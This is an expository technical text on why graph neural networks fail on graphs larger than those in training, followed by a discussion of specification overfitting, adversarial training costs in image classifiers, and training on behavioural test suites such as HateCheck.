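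Yehudai and colleagues use d-patterns to describe what a message-passing network can detect around a node. A node's 0-pattern is its starting feature, such as the type of atom. Its 1-pattern is that feature plus the number of neighbours that have each feature. Its 2-pattern is its 1-pattern plus the number of neighbours that have each 1-pattern, and so on. If all nodes start with the same feature, the 1-pattern is just the number of neighbours, or degree.

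For example, take a triangle of nodes a, b and c, with a fourth node d attached to c.

| Node | 1-pattern | 2-pattern |
|---|---|---|
| a | Degree 2 | Degree 2, with neighbours of degree 2 and 3 |
| b | Degree 2 | Degree 2, with neighbours of degree 2 and 3 |
| c | Degree 3 | Degree 3, with neighbours of degree 1, 2 and 2 |
| d | Degree 1 | Degree 1, with a neighbour of degree 3 |

After d rounds of message passing, nodes with the same d-pattern always have the same value, so no such network can distinguish a from b. Yehudai and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of d-patterns, and any choice of output for each, some network with d + 2 layers produces exactly those outputs.

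A larger graph doesn't necessarily contain new patterns. Every node in a ring has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, whether the ring has 5 nodes or 500. But attaching one more node to c gives c a degree of 4, a new pattern in a graph only one node larger.

### Perfect on small graphs and wrong on large ones

Suppose that every large graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small graphs, and that some network f with d layers solves the task at every size. Yehudai and colleagues proved that another network, with at most d + 3 layers, is also perfect on the small graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every large one. The theorem assumes a finite number of possible graphs. In slightly simplified form, the second network computes

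$$f'(G) = f(G) + C\cdot u(G)$$

where u(G) is the number of nodes in G with an unseen pattern. On small graphs u(G) is zero, so f′ and f give the same answers. On large graphs u(G) is at least 1, so f′ is wrong by at least C, and C can be any number. No test on small graphs can tell the two networks apart.

A second theorem covers tasks where the network labels each node, and allows for patterns that are rare but not absent in small graphs. If nodes with certain patterns make up 0.9% of the nodes in small graphs and 40% of those in large ones, there is a network that mislabels fewer than 1% of nodes in the small graphs and at least 40% in the large ones.

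These theorems show that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Yehudai and colleagues give a simple case where it does. A network with one linear layer has to count the edges of a graph, and every node starts with the value 1. For a graph with n nodes and m edges, its output is

$$c\,n + 2w\,m$$

where training sets c and w. Only c = 0 and w = 1/2 give the right answer for every graph. But a ring has as many edges as nodes, so on rings any pair with c + 2w = 1 is perfect. With c = 0.4 and w = 0.3, the network correctly counts 1,000 edges in a ring of 1,000 nodes. When all five nodes of a graph are neighbours of one another, it counts 8 edges instead of 10, although this graph is no larger than a training graph might be.

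Training on rings stops at the perfect pair closest to the random starting values, which is almost never the general one. Adding rings of other sizes does not help, because every ring has the same ratio of edges to nodes. Adding a chain of three nodes does help, because its ratio is different and only the general solution fits both structures.

### Holding the number of neighbours constant

Yehudai and colleagues then tested deeper networks on random graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance p of an edge, so a node in a graph of n nodes has (n − 1)p neighbours on average. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and p = 0.3, which gives about 13 neighbours per node. The test graphs had 100 nodes, which gives about 30 neighbours per node at p = 0.3 and about 15 at p = 0.15.

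In two of the tasks, a "teacher" network with random, fixed weights supplied the labels and a second network learned to copy it, which guarantees that a solution exists for every size. The table gives test errors for three-layer networks. The scale differs between tasks, so the two figures in each row can be compared only with each other.

| Task | Error with degree doubled | Error with degree about constant |
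|---|---|---|
| Copy the teacher's value for each node | 3,500 | 0.02 |
| Report each node's degree | 348 | 0.0012 |
| Copy the teacher's value for the graph | 18,000 | 0.04 |
| Count the edges | 1,800,000 | 5.1 |

The networks had learned all four tasks at the training sizes. On the larger graphs, holding the degree roughly constant reduced every error by a factor of more than 100,000, so the number of nodes alone cannot explain the failures. The figures for doubled degree are rough, because their standard deviations between runs were larger than the averages. GIN showed the same pattern with smaller reductions, by factors of about 220 to 140,000.

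Graph size may still affect edge counting even when degree is held constant. A test graph with p = 0.15 has about 740 edges and a typical training graph has about 300, so the right answer is outside the range the network learned.

Too few neighbours also caused errors. When Yehudai and colleagues varied p between 0.05 and 0.5 on graphs of 100 nodes, the error was lowest at 0.15, where the degree matched that of the training graphs. Networks trained on large graphs also failed on small ones when p was held constant. On graphs of 50 nodes, networks trained on graphs of 190 to 200 nodes had about 300 times the error of networks trained on graphs of 90 to 100 nodes.

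A tester who controls or reports only the average degree can still miss changes in the most connected nodes. In another experiment, Yehudai and colleagues built each graph one node at a time and linked every new node to four existing ones, favouring those that already had many neighbours. The average degree in such a graph never exceeds eight, but the most connected nodes gain more and more neighbours as the graph grows. Networks with two or three layers learned to count edges in graphs of 10 to 50 nodes, but did worse as the test graphs grew towards 500 nodes.

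### When the common class becomes the rare one

Yehudai and colleagues measured how much the 2-patterns of the small and large graphs differ in seven real datasets. They used the total variation distance over the most common patterns. This distance is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of patterns and 1 if they share none. It does not predict the fall in accuracy well. Their plain GNN lost 9.6 points on NCI1, where the distance is 0.16, and 9.2 points on the Twitch social networks, where it is 1.

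Splitting these datasets by size also changes the class balance, which directly affects accuracy. In PROTEINS, class A makes up 42% of the small graphs and 90% of the large ones, so always answering A would beat the plain network on the large graphs. A developer who had only the small graphs would see B as the more common class, but a program that always answered B would be right on 58% of the small graphs and only 10% of the large ones.

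In NCI1 the majority class switches in the other direction, from A to B. Class A makes up 62% of the small graphs and 19% of the large ones, so on the large graphs always answering A scores 19% and always answering B scores 81%. The plain network scored 66%.

The same reversal occurs in all seven datasets. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Pattern distance | Network, small graphs | Network, large graphs | Always the majority class in training, large graphs | Always the other class, large graphs |
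|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 20.3 | 79.7 |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 19.2 | 80.8 |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 21.4 | 78.6 |
| PROTEINS | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 9.8 | 90.2 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| Deezer | 1.00 | 56.5 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| Twitch | 1.00 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 41.9 | 58.1 |

On five of the seven datasets, the network did worse on the large graphs than a program that always gave the best constant answer for those graphs. The comparison is unfair because choosing that answer requires knowing the test labels. On every dataset, the network beat the constant answer that a developer could have chosen from the training data.

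A change in class proportions is called label shift, and it can produce a fall in accuracy without any loss of ability. Suppose a network classifies 84% of class A and 62% of class B correctly in NCI1, at every size. Its accuracy would be

$$0.623\times 84\% + 0.377\times 62\% \approx 75.7\%$$

on the small graphs and

$$0.192\times 84\% + 0.808\times 62\% \approx 66.2\%$$

on the large ones. The real network scored 75.5% and 65.9%. The whole fall could therefore come from a network that favours the class it met more often in training, with no effect of size on either class.

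Other results suggest that label shift is not the full explanation. The imaginary network would have a Matthews correlation coefficient of about 0.36 on the large NCI1 graphs, but the three networks that Buffelli and colleagues trained without their method scored only 0.17 to 0.19 on this split. The comparison is indirect because these were different networks, but it suggests that networks also lose some ability on the larger molecules.

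Label shift also makes improvements hard to interpret. Yehudai and colleagues pretrained the network to predict a summary of each node's d-pattern, using unlabelled graphs of both sizes. On PROTEINS, this raised accuracy on the large graphs from 76.0% to 84.7%. The network may have learned better representations of the new patterns, or it may just have predicted A more often, which would also raise accuracy on these graphs.

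### How much 112 graphs can show

The PROTEINS test set has 112 graphs. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n graphs, about 95% of such test sets give a score within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of p. For p = 0.76 and n = 112, the margin is 7.9 percentage points, so a score of 76% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 84%. The difference between the network's scores on small and large proteins was 0.6 points. The gain of 8.7 points from pretraining amounts to about ten proteins.

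The margin is 4.6 points for the 412 large graphs of NCI1 and 0.8 for the 14,746 of Twitch. Reducing it to 3 points on PROTEINS would take about 780 large graphs. For these to be the largest 10%, the collection would need about 7,800 proteins instead of 1,113. Testing on a larger share of the existing graphs would also reduce the margin, but it would include smaller graphs and so narrow the difference in size.

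This margin accounts only for the choice of test graphs. The score on the large proteins also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points.

### Assuming that size does not affect the label

Methods for handling larger graphs need some assumption about what stays the same as graphs grow. Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro (2021), in *Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations*, start from the assumption that the relation between graph and label is the same in training and test:

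$$P_{train}(Y\mid G) = P_{test}(Y\mid G)$$

If the training and test sets have no sizes in common, this is not enough to make predictions, because no graph occurs in both. Bevilacqua and colleagues therefore add a causal model in which each graph comes from a hidden rule, called a graphon, that gives the chance of an edge between any two nodes. The graphon determines the label, apart from random noise. A separate hidden factor determines the number of nodes.

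Under this model, the density of any small shape should be about the same in small and large graphs. The density of triangles, for example, is the fraction of three-node sets that form a triangle. Bevilacqua and colleagues compute such densities and base the prediction on them.

They tested the idea on random graphs where the label is the edge probability, either 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Training graphs had 80 nodes and test graphs had 140. Ordinary networks classified new 80-node graphs perfectly, but on the larger graphs accuracy fell to 65% for PNA, 64% for GIN and 88% for GCN. The density method stayed at 100%.

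A network that relied on degree would make errors of this kind. Nodes in the training graphs have about 40 neighbours when the probability is 0.5 and 63 when it is 0.8. Nodes in a 140-node graph with probability 0.5 have about 70, so the network would classify that graph as 0.8. It could be right on at most two of the three classes, which is close to the scores of PNA and GIN.

Density is the right property to hold constant in this test, but Yehudai's networks worked on larger graphs when degree was constant. Density and degree can't both stay constant as graphs get larger, because at constant density, degree grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The right choice depends on how the graphs grow and what the label measures.

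The densities also need large graphs before the proof guarantees anything. For shapes of up to k nodes, of which there are F kinds, the chance that any density differs by more than ε between graphs of $N_1$ and $N_2$ nodes is at most

$$2F\left(e^{-\varepsilon^2 N_1/8k^2} + e^{-\varepsilon^2 N_2/8k^2}\right)$$

With k = 3 there are four connected shapes: a node, an edge, a chain of three and a triangle. For ε = 0.1, both graphs would need about 42,000 nodes to reduce this bound to 5%. The experiment shows that the densities can be stable enough at 80 nodes, but the proof does not cover graphs that small.

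The causal model does not fit some of the datasets in the standard split. If size has no connection with the label, each class must make up the same share of small graphs as of large ones, but in PROTEINS and NCI1 the shares differ. Density also cannot stay constant across molecules of different sizes, because a molecule of 61 atoms would need about three times as many bonds per atom as one of 20, and an atom can form only a limited number of bonds.

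The relation between graph and label can also change if people label large graphs by a different procedure, as Kempinski and Kachman did for their largest flow problems. A model that computed the exact answer at every size would appear to get worse on those problems.

Bevilacqua and colleagues also made a test in which graph size is misleading. They used brain scans from 71 people with schizophrenia and 74 without. All training graphs had 264 nodes, but they processed the test scans of people without schizophrenia to produce graphs with about 40% fewer nodes. GIN's accuracy fell from 74% to 36%, worse than guessing, while the density method stayed at 72%. Because they shrank the graphs of only one class, the test measures the effect of an artificial link between size and label, not how well the networks would handle smaller graphs from both groups.

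### Rings in biological graphs

Larger molecules and proteins also tend to have longer rings. Li, Koutra and Yan (2023), in *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, argue that this is a main reason models fail on such graphs, and that d-patterns do not capture it. For example, a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles have identical d-patterns at every depth, because every node has two neighbours, even though the rings differ in length.

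The argument would help explain NCI1, where small and large graphs have similar patterns but accuracy still falls. If the patterns stay the same, so do the values the network computes at the nodes. The errors must then come from something that affects the label without affecting the patterns, and ring length is a candidate. But the distance of 0.16 covers only common 2-patterns, and a network with three layers also responds to 3-patterns, which may still differ.

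Li and colleagues compared graphs by their spectra, the eigenvalues of a matrix that records which nodes are neighbours, adjusted for degree. These eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 at any graph size, and some GNNs compute their outputs from them. For each graph, Li and colleagues measured how far its distribution of eigenvalues was from those of the 20 graphs closest in size, and from those of all the remaining graphs. Across five biological datasets, the second distance was 162% to 208% larger than the first.

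They then broke the rings by removing edges. In a separate experiment, they lengthened the rings of small graphs by inserting nodes until the average ring length matched that of large graphs. The results for NCI1 were as follows.

| Graphs | Distance between different sizes | Distance between similar sizes | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00566 | 0.00215 | 164% |
| Rings broken | 0.00547 | 0.00173 | 216% |
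| Ring lengths matched | 0.00566 | 0.00242 | 134% |

The measurements by Li and colleagues are weak evidence that ring length causes the difference in spectrum between small and large graphs. They conclude that matching ring lengths reduces this difference, but the distance between graphs of different sizes did not change. The relative difference fell only because graphs of similar size became less alike. In the other four datasets, the distance between different sizes also changed by less than 2%.

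Changing the models gives more direct evidence. Li and colleagues used a specially designed form of attention to give GNNs ring information, and F1 scores (which combine the rates of false alarms and misses) rose by up to 8% on graphs 2 to 10 times as large as those in training. Some of that gain may be unrelated to size, since ring information could also help on small molecules.

The survey *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, August 2026) notes that nobody has established the ring explanation beyond biological graphs. It lists as an open question which structural properties control whether a model transfers to graphs of a different size.

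### Changing size and structure separately

The generator in *GraphUniverse* creates families of graphs whose nodes belong to communities. The tester chooses the number of nodes, the average degree and the homophily, which is the tendency of nodes to link to others in their own community. When the number of nodes increases, the generator lowers the chance of each edge to keep the average degree at the chosen value.

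This design helps interpret the small performance drop of about 2% that GraphUniverse found when models assigned nodes to communities in larger graphs. GraphUniverse controlled average degree, as did the successful half of Yehudai's experiment. GIN still failed to count triangles in the larger graphs, so controlling average degree is not enough for a task whose answer sums contributions from the whole graph.

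The same study shifted average degree by 4 and homophily by 0.1. The effects depended on the training graphs as well as the model. Raising homophily could harm a model trained on low-homophily graphs but help the same type of model trained on medium-homophily graphs. GIN was highly sensitive to changes in degree if its training graphs had few edges. So a result such as "robust to a change in degree" applies to a model together with the range of graphs it was trained on.

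In one comparison, model rankings on GraphUniverse's graphs correlated positively with rankings on all five real datasets. The comparison used each dataset's original task and did not increase graph size, so it is stronger evidence that the graphs are realistic than that the size test is. The generator also produces little structure beyond communities and degrees, so it is unsuitable for testing the explanation based on rings.

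*When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* separates the size of a graph from the process that generated it, both in theory and in an experiment. For two graphs with their own graphons, the difference between a model's outputs is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_{gra} + \varepsilon_2$$

The terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ measure how far each graph is from its own graphon because the graph has finitely many nodes. They shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, so going from 128 nodes to 2,048 reduces them by about two thirds. The middle term is the distance between the two graphons, which does not shrink as the graphs get larger.

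In the experiment, a model had to tell which of eight graphons had generated a graph. The training graphs had 128 to 1,024 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 2,048. With the best mix of training sizes, the test error was below 5%, including on the largest graphs. The researchers then replaced half of the test graphs with graphs from altered graphons. The error hardly changed on the unaltered half but rose sharply on the other half, even with the smallest alteration.

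The paper concludes that models can handle a change of generating process at familiar sizes, but that the change is much harder to handle when the graphs are also larger than any in training. It reports errors for this experiment separately for familiar and altered graphons but doesn't break them down further by size, so they are only indirect evidence about the two changes combined. The test also assumes that a graph from an altered graphon keeps its original label, but a strong enough alteration could make another label more suitable, as with large changes to a photograph. The theory covers only dense graphs, where degree grows with size, and molecular graphs are not dense.

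### Sums, averages and continuity

The way a model combines values partly determines, before any training, how it responds to input size. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) begin *On Transferring Transferability* by asking which larger input should count as equivalent to a given small one. For a set of numbers, the larger input could duplicate every number or add zeros.

| | Numbers 2 and 4 | Every number duplicated | Two zeros added |
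|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averages respect duplication, and sums respect added zeros. The maximum respects duplication, but added zeros would change it if all the numbers were negative.

A model transfers across sizes, in the sense of Levin and colleagues, if it gives equivalent inputs the same output and its output changes continuously as the input changes. In the most useful case there is a constant L such that

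$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\cdot d(x, x')$$

for inputs x and x′ of any two sizes, where the distance d treats equivalent inputs as identical. If a large input is close to some small input in this sense, the model's outputs for the two must also be close.

The effect appears even in untrained networks. Levin and colleagues gave networks with random weights larger and larger samples from one normal distribution. The output grew without limit when the network summed its inputs, but approached a fixed value when it averaged them. In trained networks, averaging worked best on larger sets when the task depended on the distribution of the points, and taking the maximum worked best when the task was to find the point furthest from the origin.

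For graphs, Levin and colleagues replace every node with the same number of copies. Two copies of each node double every degree, so this is again a theory of dense graphs. Networks that add up messages, like those in Yehudai's experiments, react so strongly to degree because a node with twice as many neighbours receives twice the total. Averaging the messages avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On a task based on the density of triangles, a message-passing network that provably transferred across sizes still did badly, because it could not detect triangles at any size.

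*Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters* (Maehara and NT, 2021) uses a notion of distance that doesn't require dense graphs. Two graphs are close if small samples from them look alike, where a sample consists of a few random nodes, some of their neighbours, and so on. Such samples are enough to estimate the density of triangles at any graph size, but not the number of nodes, the highest degree or whether the graph is connected. Removing the only edge between two huge halves of a graph disconnects it, but a small sample would almost never include that edge.

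For functions that are smooth under this distance, Maehara and NT prove that

$$\text{error on large graphs} \;\le\; \text{error on small graphs} + 2W + \lambda$$

W is the distance between the collections of small and large graphs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single smooth rule achieves on both collections. If small and large graphs follow different rules, λ is large, and low training error and similar structure don't guarantee low error on large graphs. A fall in accuracy on a size split doesn't show whether W or λ is responsible. The bound is of little direct use for choosing a training set, because the number of training graphs in the full theorem grows as a triple exponential of the desired accuracy.

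### Controls for a size split

Reporting accuracy separately for each class, along with the class proportions at each size, costs nothing and exposes label shift. The tester can then calculate what the accuracy on large graphs would be at the training proportions. For PROTEINS it would be

$$0.42\,a + 0.58\,b$$

where a and b are the accuracies on large graphs of classes A and B. This corrected score is noisier than the plain one, because 58% of its weight falls on the 11 large graphs of class B. If a and b are both near 76%, the margin grows from 8 points to about 15. For NCI1, with 79 large graphs in the rarer class, it would be about 7. Discarding graphs of class A until the proportions match would be worse, since only 19 of the 112 proteins would remain and the margin would be about 19 points.

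A tester can find out how hard large graphs are in themselves by training a second model on a set that includes some of them, like the mixed models in WILDS. If the second model does no better than the first on the remaining large graphs, the lack of large graphs in training is probably not the main problem. The tester has to take the extra training graphs from the test set, which again widens the margin of error for small collections.

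A tester can check whether size matters beyond local structure by comparing the degrees, d-patterns and ring lengths of the small and large graphs, then running a second split at constant size. This split would hold out small graphs with patterns that the other small graphs lack. If accuracy falls as far on them as on the large graphs, new patterns are enough to explain the failure. If it hardly falls, the tester can next examine rings, totals outside the training range, or a change in the labels.

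Some collections have too few large graphs for all these comparisons. Generated graphs with the same degrees and class proportions at every size can make up part of the shortage if the generator also reproduces the structure that the real labels depend on.

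## What happens when systems are trained to pass the tests

Developers use these tests to improve models as well as to measure them. They may add altered photographs to the training set, or keep whichever version of a network does best on large graphs. The test score usually rises, but the property the test is meant to measure may improve much less, and accuracy on ordinary data may fall.

### Specification overfitting

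Roth and colleagues use the term specification overfitting for cases where a developer's efforts raise the score on one specification but lower the task metric or the score on another specification. Let f be the model before these efforts and f′ the model after them. With A for task accuracy, $T_1$ for the test the developer worked on and $T_2$ for another test, the condition is

$$S(f',T_1) > S(f,T_1) \quad\text{but}\quad A(f') < A(f) \;\text{ or }\; S(f',T_2) < S(f,T_2)$$

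A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative shows how this differs from two more familiar failures.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | The classifier memorises its training reviews | High accuracy on those reviews, low accuracy on new ones |
| Faulty main objective | The training labels come from people paid to be kind about films | High accuracy on new reviews with such labels, but little use to anyone |
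| Specification overfitting | Training for stability under typing errors teaches it to answer "positive" every time | A perfect score on the typing-error test, but half the reviews wrong |

The usual precaution against overfitting is to keep some cases out of training. Holding out cases would not help in the last row, because a classifier that always answers "positive" also passes cases with typing errors that it has never seen.

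The definition also covers deliberate tradeoffs. A developer who gives up two points of accuracy to gain forty points of robustness meets it, though many users would welcome that tradeoff. Whether it is a good one depends on what the system is used for.

### Direct and indirect optimisation

Roth and colleagues distinguish two ways of optimising for a specification. In direct optimisation, the developer trains on the measured quantity, for example by adding it to the loss or by training on examples made like those in the test. In indirect optimisation, the developer trains for something else that should help. Buffelli's method, which penalises a model for treating a graph and its shrunken copy differently, is indirect because training never uses a large graph.

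Direct optimisation usually raises the score faster, but it makes the score harder to interpret, since the model may have learned how the test examples are made. Whether a developer is optimising directly for the test is not always clear-cut. For example, a developer who trains on images from one adversarial search and tests with AutoAttack, which combines four searches, is training on images made in a similar way to the test images.

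### Adversarial training step by step

The best-known direct method is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* writes it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most harmful change δ to each of the n training images. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low on the changed images. Training alternates between these two steps.

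1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network to find a harmful change for each image. For CIFAR-10, the 2017 experiments used seven steps of two brightness levels each, within a budget of eight.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss.
5. Go on to the next batch, and attack the updated network.

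Step 4 can lower the worst-case loss even though the worst change for each image shifts whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem shows that moving against the gradient at the worst-case image reduces this loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Real networks and attacks don't meet either condition exactly, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily in the experiments.

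The attack makes training take much more compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

Training on attacks that take less computation can ruin the result. When the 2017 team trained networks on one-step attacks that allowed large perturbations, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images that such attacks produce. They did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD, so they met both parts of the definition of specification overfitting.

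### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

The larger CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 paper correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack.

Papers on robust models usually report their accuracy on unaltered images, but seldom what an ordinary model would have achieved. Bunzel measured the difference for all 186 models on four RobustBench rankings in July 2026. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

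| Ranking | Models | Behind the best ordinary model | Ten most robust models, behind the best ordinary model | Behind an ordinary model of the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 (30 models) |

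The last column comes closest to measuring how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. It includes only robust models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, whereas the best ordinary models often have better architectures. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because about a quarter of the robust models in the first row had extra training data, which tends to raise their accuracy, and the ordinary ImageNet networks were trained with an older recipe that has since been improved.

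Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often somebody attacks the system. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is right on 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. Suppose that the best ordinary model is right on 99.5% of unaltered images and on none of the attacked ones. If a share q of all images is under attack, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when

$$75.3\,q > 5.9\,(1-q)$$

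which means when q is above about 7%. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 16%. A system that rarely meets an attacker would therefore make more mistakes with the robust model, although a rare attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

In some tasks, any model that resists attack must lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose each input has two features and the label is +1 or −1. Feature A has size 1 and the same sign as the label 90% of the time. Feature B has size 0.1 and always has the same sign as the label. A model that relies on B is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can change B from 0.1 to −0.1, or the reverse, and make the model always wrong. A model that relies on A is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

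Adversarial training would choose A. For a linear model with weights w and score s(x), the worst attack lowers the margin y·s(x) by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so training minimises the average of

$$\log\Big(1+e^{-\left(y\,s(x)\,-\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1\right)}\Big)$$

Any positive weight on B raises the margin by 0.1 times the weight but lowers it by 0.2 times the weight, so the best weight on B is zero.

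A more capable model would do no better, because changing B from 0.1 to −0.1 produces an input that also occurs in the data with the opposite label. Any model that classifies every original input correctly therefore misclassifies every attacked one.

This also means that the attack in the example does not preserve labels. If every change within the budget left the correct answer the same, a model that always gave the correct answer would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Any trade-off between accuracy and robustness would then have to come from too little data, too small a network or a poor training method. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether changes within the budget preserve labels. Bunzel cites work on both sides. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) treat the trade-off as inherent, while Pang and colleagues (2022) argue for a definition of robustness that is compatible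 with accuracy.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) looks for a built-in weakness in the network's last layer. That layer usually multiplies the image's feature vector by a reference vector for each class. Wang compares it with a layer that measures the distance from the feature vector to the centre of each class. In a ResNet-50 with the usual layer, feature vectors averaged 67° from the reference vector of their own class. At that angle, a change a tenth as long as the feature vector can alter the class score by 25%. In a second ResNet-50 with the distance layer, the average angle was 74°, and the same change would alter the distance by at most 8% if the feature vector and the class centre's vector were equally long. Wang concludes that sensitivity helps a network separate similar classes but also makes it easier to attack.

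The argument has a gap, because a classifier's answer depends on which class scores best, and not on the percentage by which one score moves. Squaring the distance to a class centre $w_i$ gives

$$\|z-w_i\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot w_i + \|w_i\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest centre has the highest value of $z\cdot w_i - \|w_i\|^2/2$. This is an ordinary last layer with a particular constant added for each class, and the same change in features would flip its answer. Any real difference between Wang's networks under attack must come from what they learned in training or from how well the attack worked on each.

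Later scores suggest that much of the early loss of accuracy on unaltered images was avoidable. The current CIFAR-10 leader is about six points more accurate on unaltered images than the PGD-trained network of 2017, and about 31 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Network size was already important in 2017. The smallest networks could learn the task from unaltered images, but after adversarial training they gave the same answer for every image.

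Bartoldson and colleagues measured what further growth would bring. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Better artificial images lowered both B and E. With good images, the best way to use ten times more computation was to make the network about 3.6 times larger and the dataset about 2.7 times larger.

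Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record, after training on 300 million artificial images. But the fitted curve flattens near 90%, and they estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The estimate is very rough because it extends the curve more than eight powers of ten beyond their largest training run. It also covers only robust accuracy, so it does not predict the gap in ordinary accuracy.

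A small human study may explain the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best model, and estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of all the attacked images. If so, as many as 10 of the model's 26 points of error may not be real mistakes. Labels at 8/255 may therefore need more care than earlier experiments with larger budgets suggested. Attacks on robust networks seem to produce changes that people notice too, so the problem may grow as models improve.

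### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

Robustness to one kind of change carries over only partly to others. The CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ∞ changes had a robust accuracy of only 7.8% under ℓ1 changes. Training at 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most eight brightness steps, while the ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker move twelve values all the way from black to white. The model trained for ℓ1 changes kept more of its robustness under ℓ∞ changes.

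Larger changes of the same kind can also make a robust model fail. The MNIST network in the 2017 paper was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack at 0.3, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. It also seemed to resist quite large ℓ2 changes, although the researchers tested this only with PGD.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models on six kinds of change, including random noise, masks over parts of the image, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 networks more robust to changes of structure but not to changes of colour. Across all the models, ten times more training data lowered the success rate of the attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen datasets did better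 than others trained on much larger ones. A developer who needs robustness to several kinds of change therefore has to test each of them, including some that training did not cover.

### Training on test suites with whole groups held out

Language researchers have made that kind of check systematic. Test suites like CheckList's group the abilities they test into broader categories, such as negation. If a developer trains on half the cases for an ability and tests on the other half, a good score may only mean that the model has learned the template used to write them. Holding out a whole ability or category is a stricter test.

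In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) did this with a suite of 3,728 short texts for testing hate-speech detectors. The suite covers 29 abilities in 11 categories, and its hateful texts target seven groups of people. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, first on ordinary tweets and then on part of the suite. They repeated the second stage with a different part held out each time.

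Accuracy rose on held-out abilities and even more on held-out target groups, which appear in the same templates as the other groups. It did not rise on held-out categories, and it fell on ordinary tweets. The suite's misspelt texts are all hateful, and the model seems to have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate. One harmless tweet asking for a scholarship was written with a space after every letter. The model's estimate of the chance that it was harmless fell from 98% before training on the suite to 1% afterwards.

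The gains on held-out abilities are probably a little too high. The model never trained on the held-out cases, but half of them went into the validation set, which the researchers used to choose the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training.

In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) extended the method to three other tasks: rating film reviews, spotting duplicate questions, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. In one version, they trained BERT on ordinary data and then on the suite alone. On the passage task, the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, although the reported scores imply that it passed roughly nine in ten of the suite's tests.

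The model could pass the suite and still fail on ordinary questions because of the kinds of cases the suite contains. Some use simple made-up passages with known answers, and the model learned to answer those. Others use real Wikipedia passages but require only that the answer stay the same after a typing error or similar change. The model could pass these by always giving the first word, a full stop or nothing. The ordinary questions are also about Wikipedia passages, so it gave the same useless answers to them.

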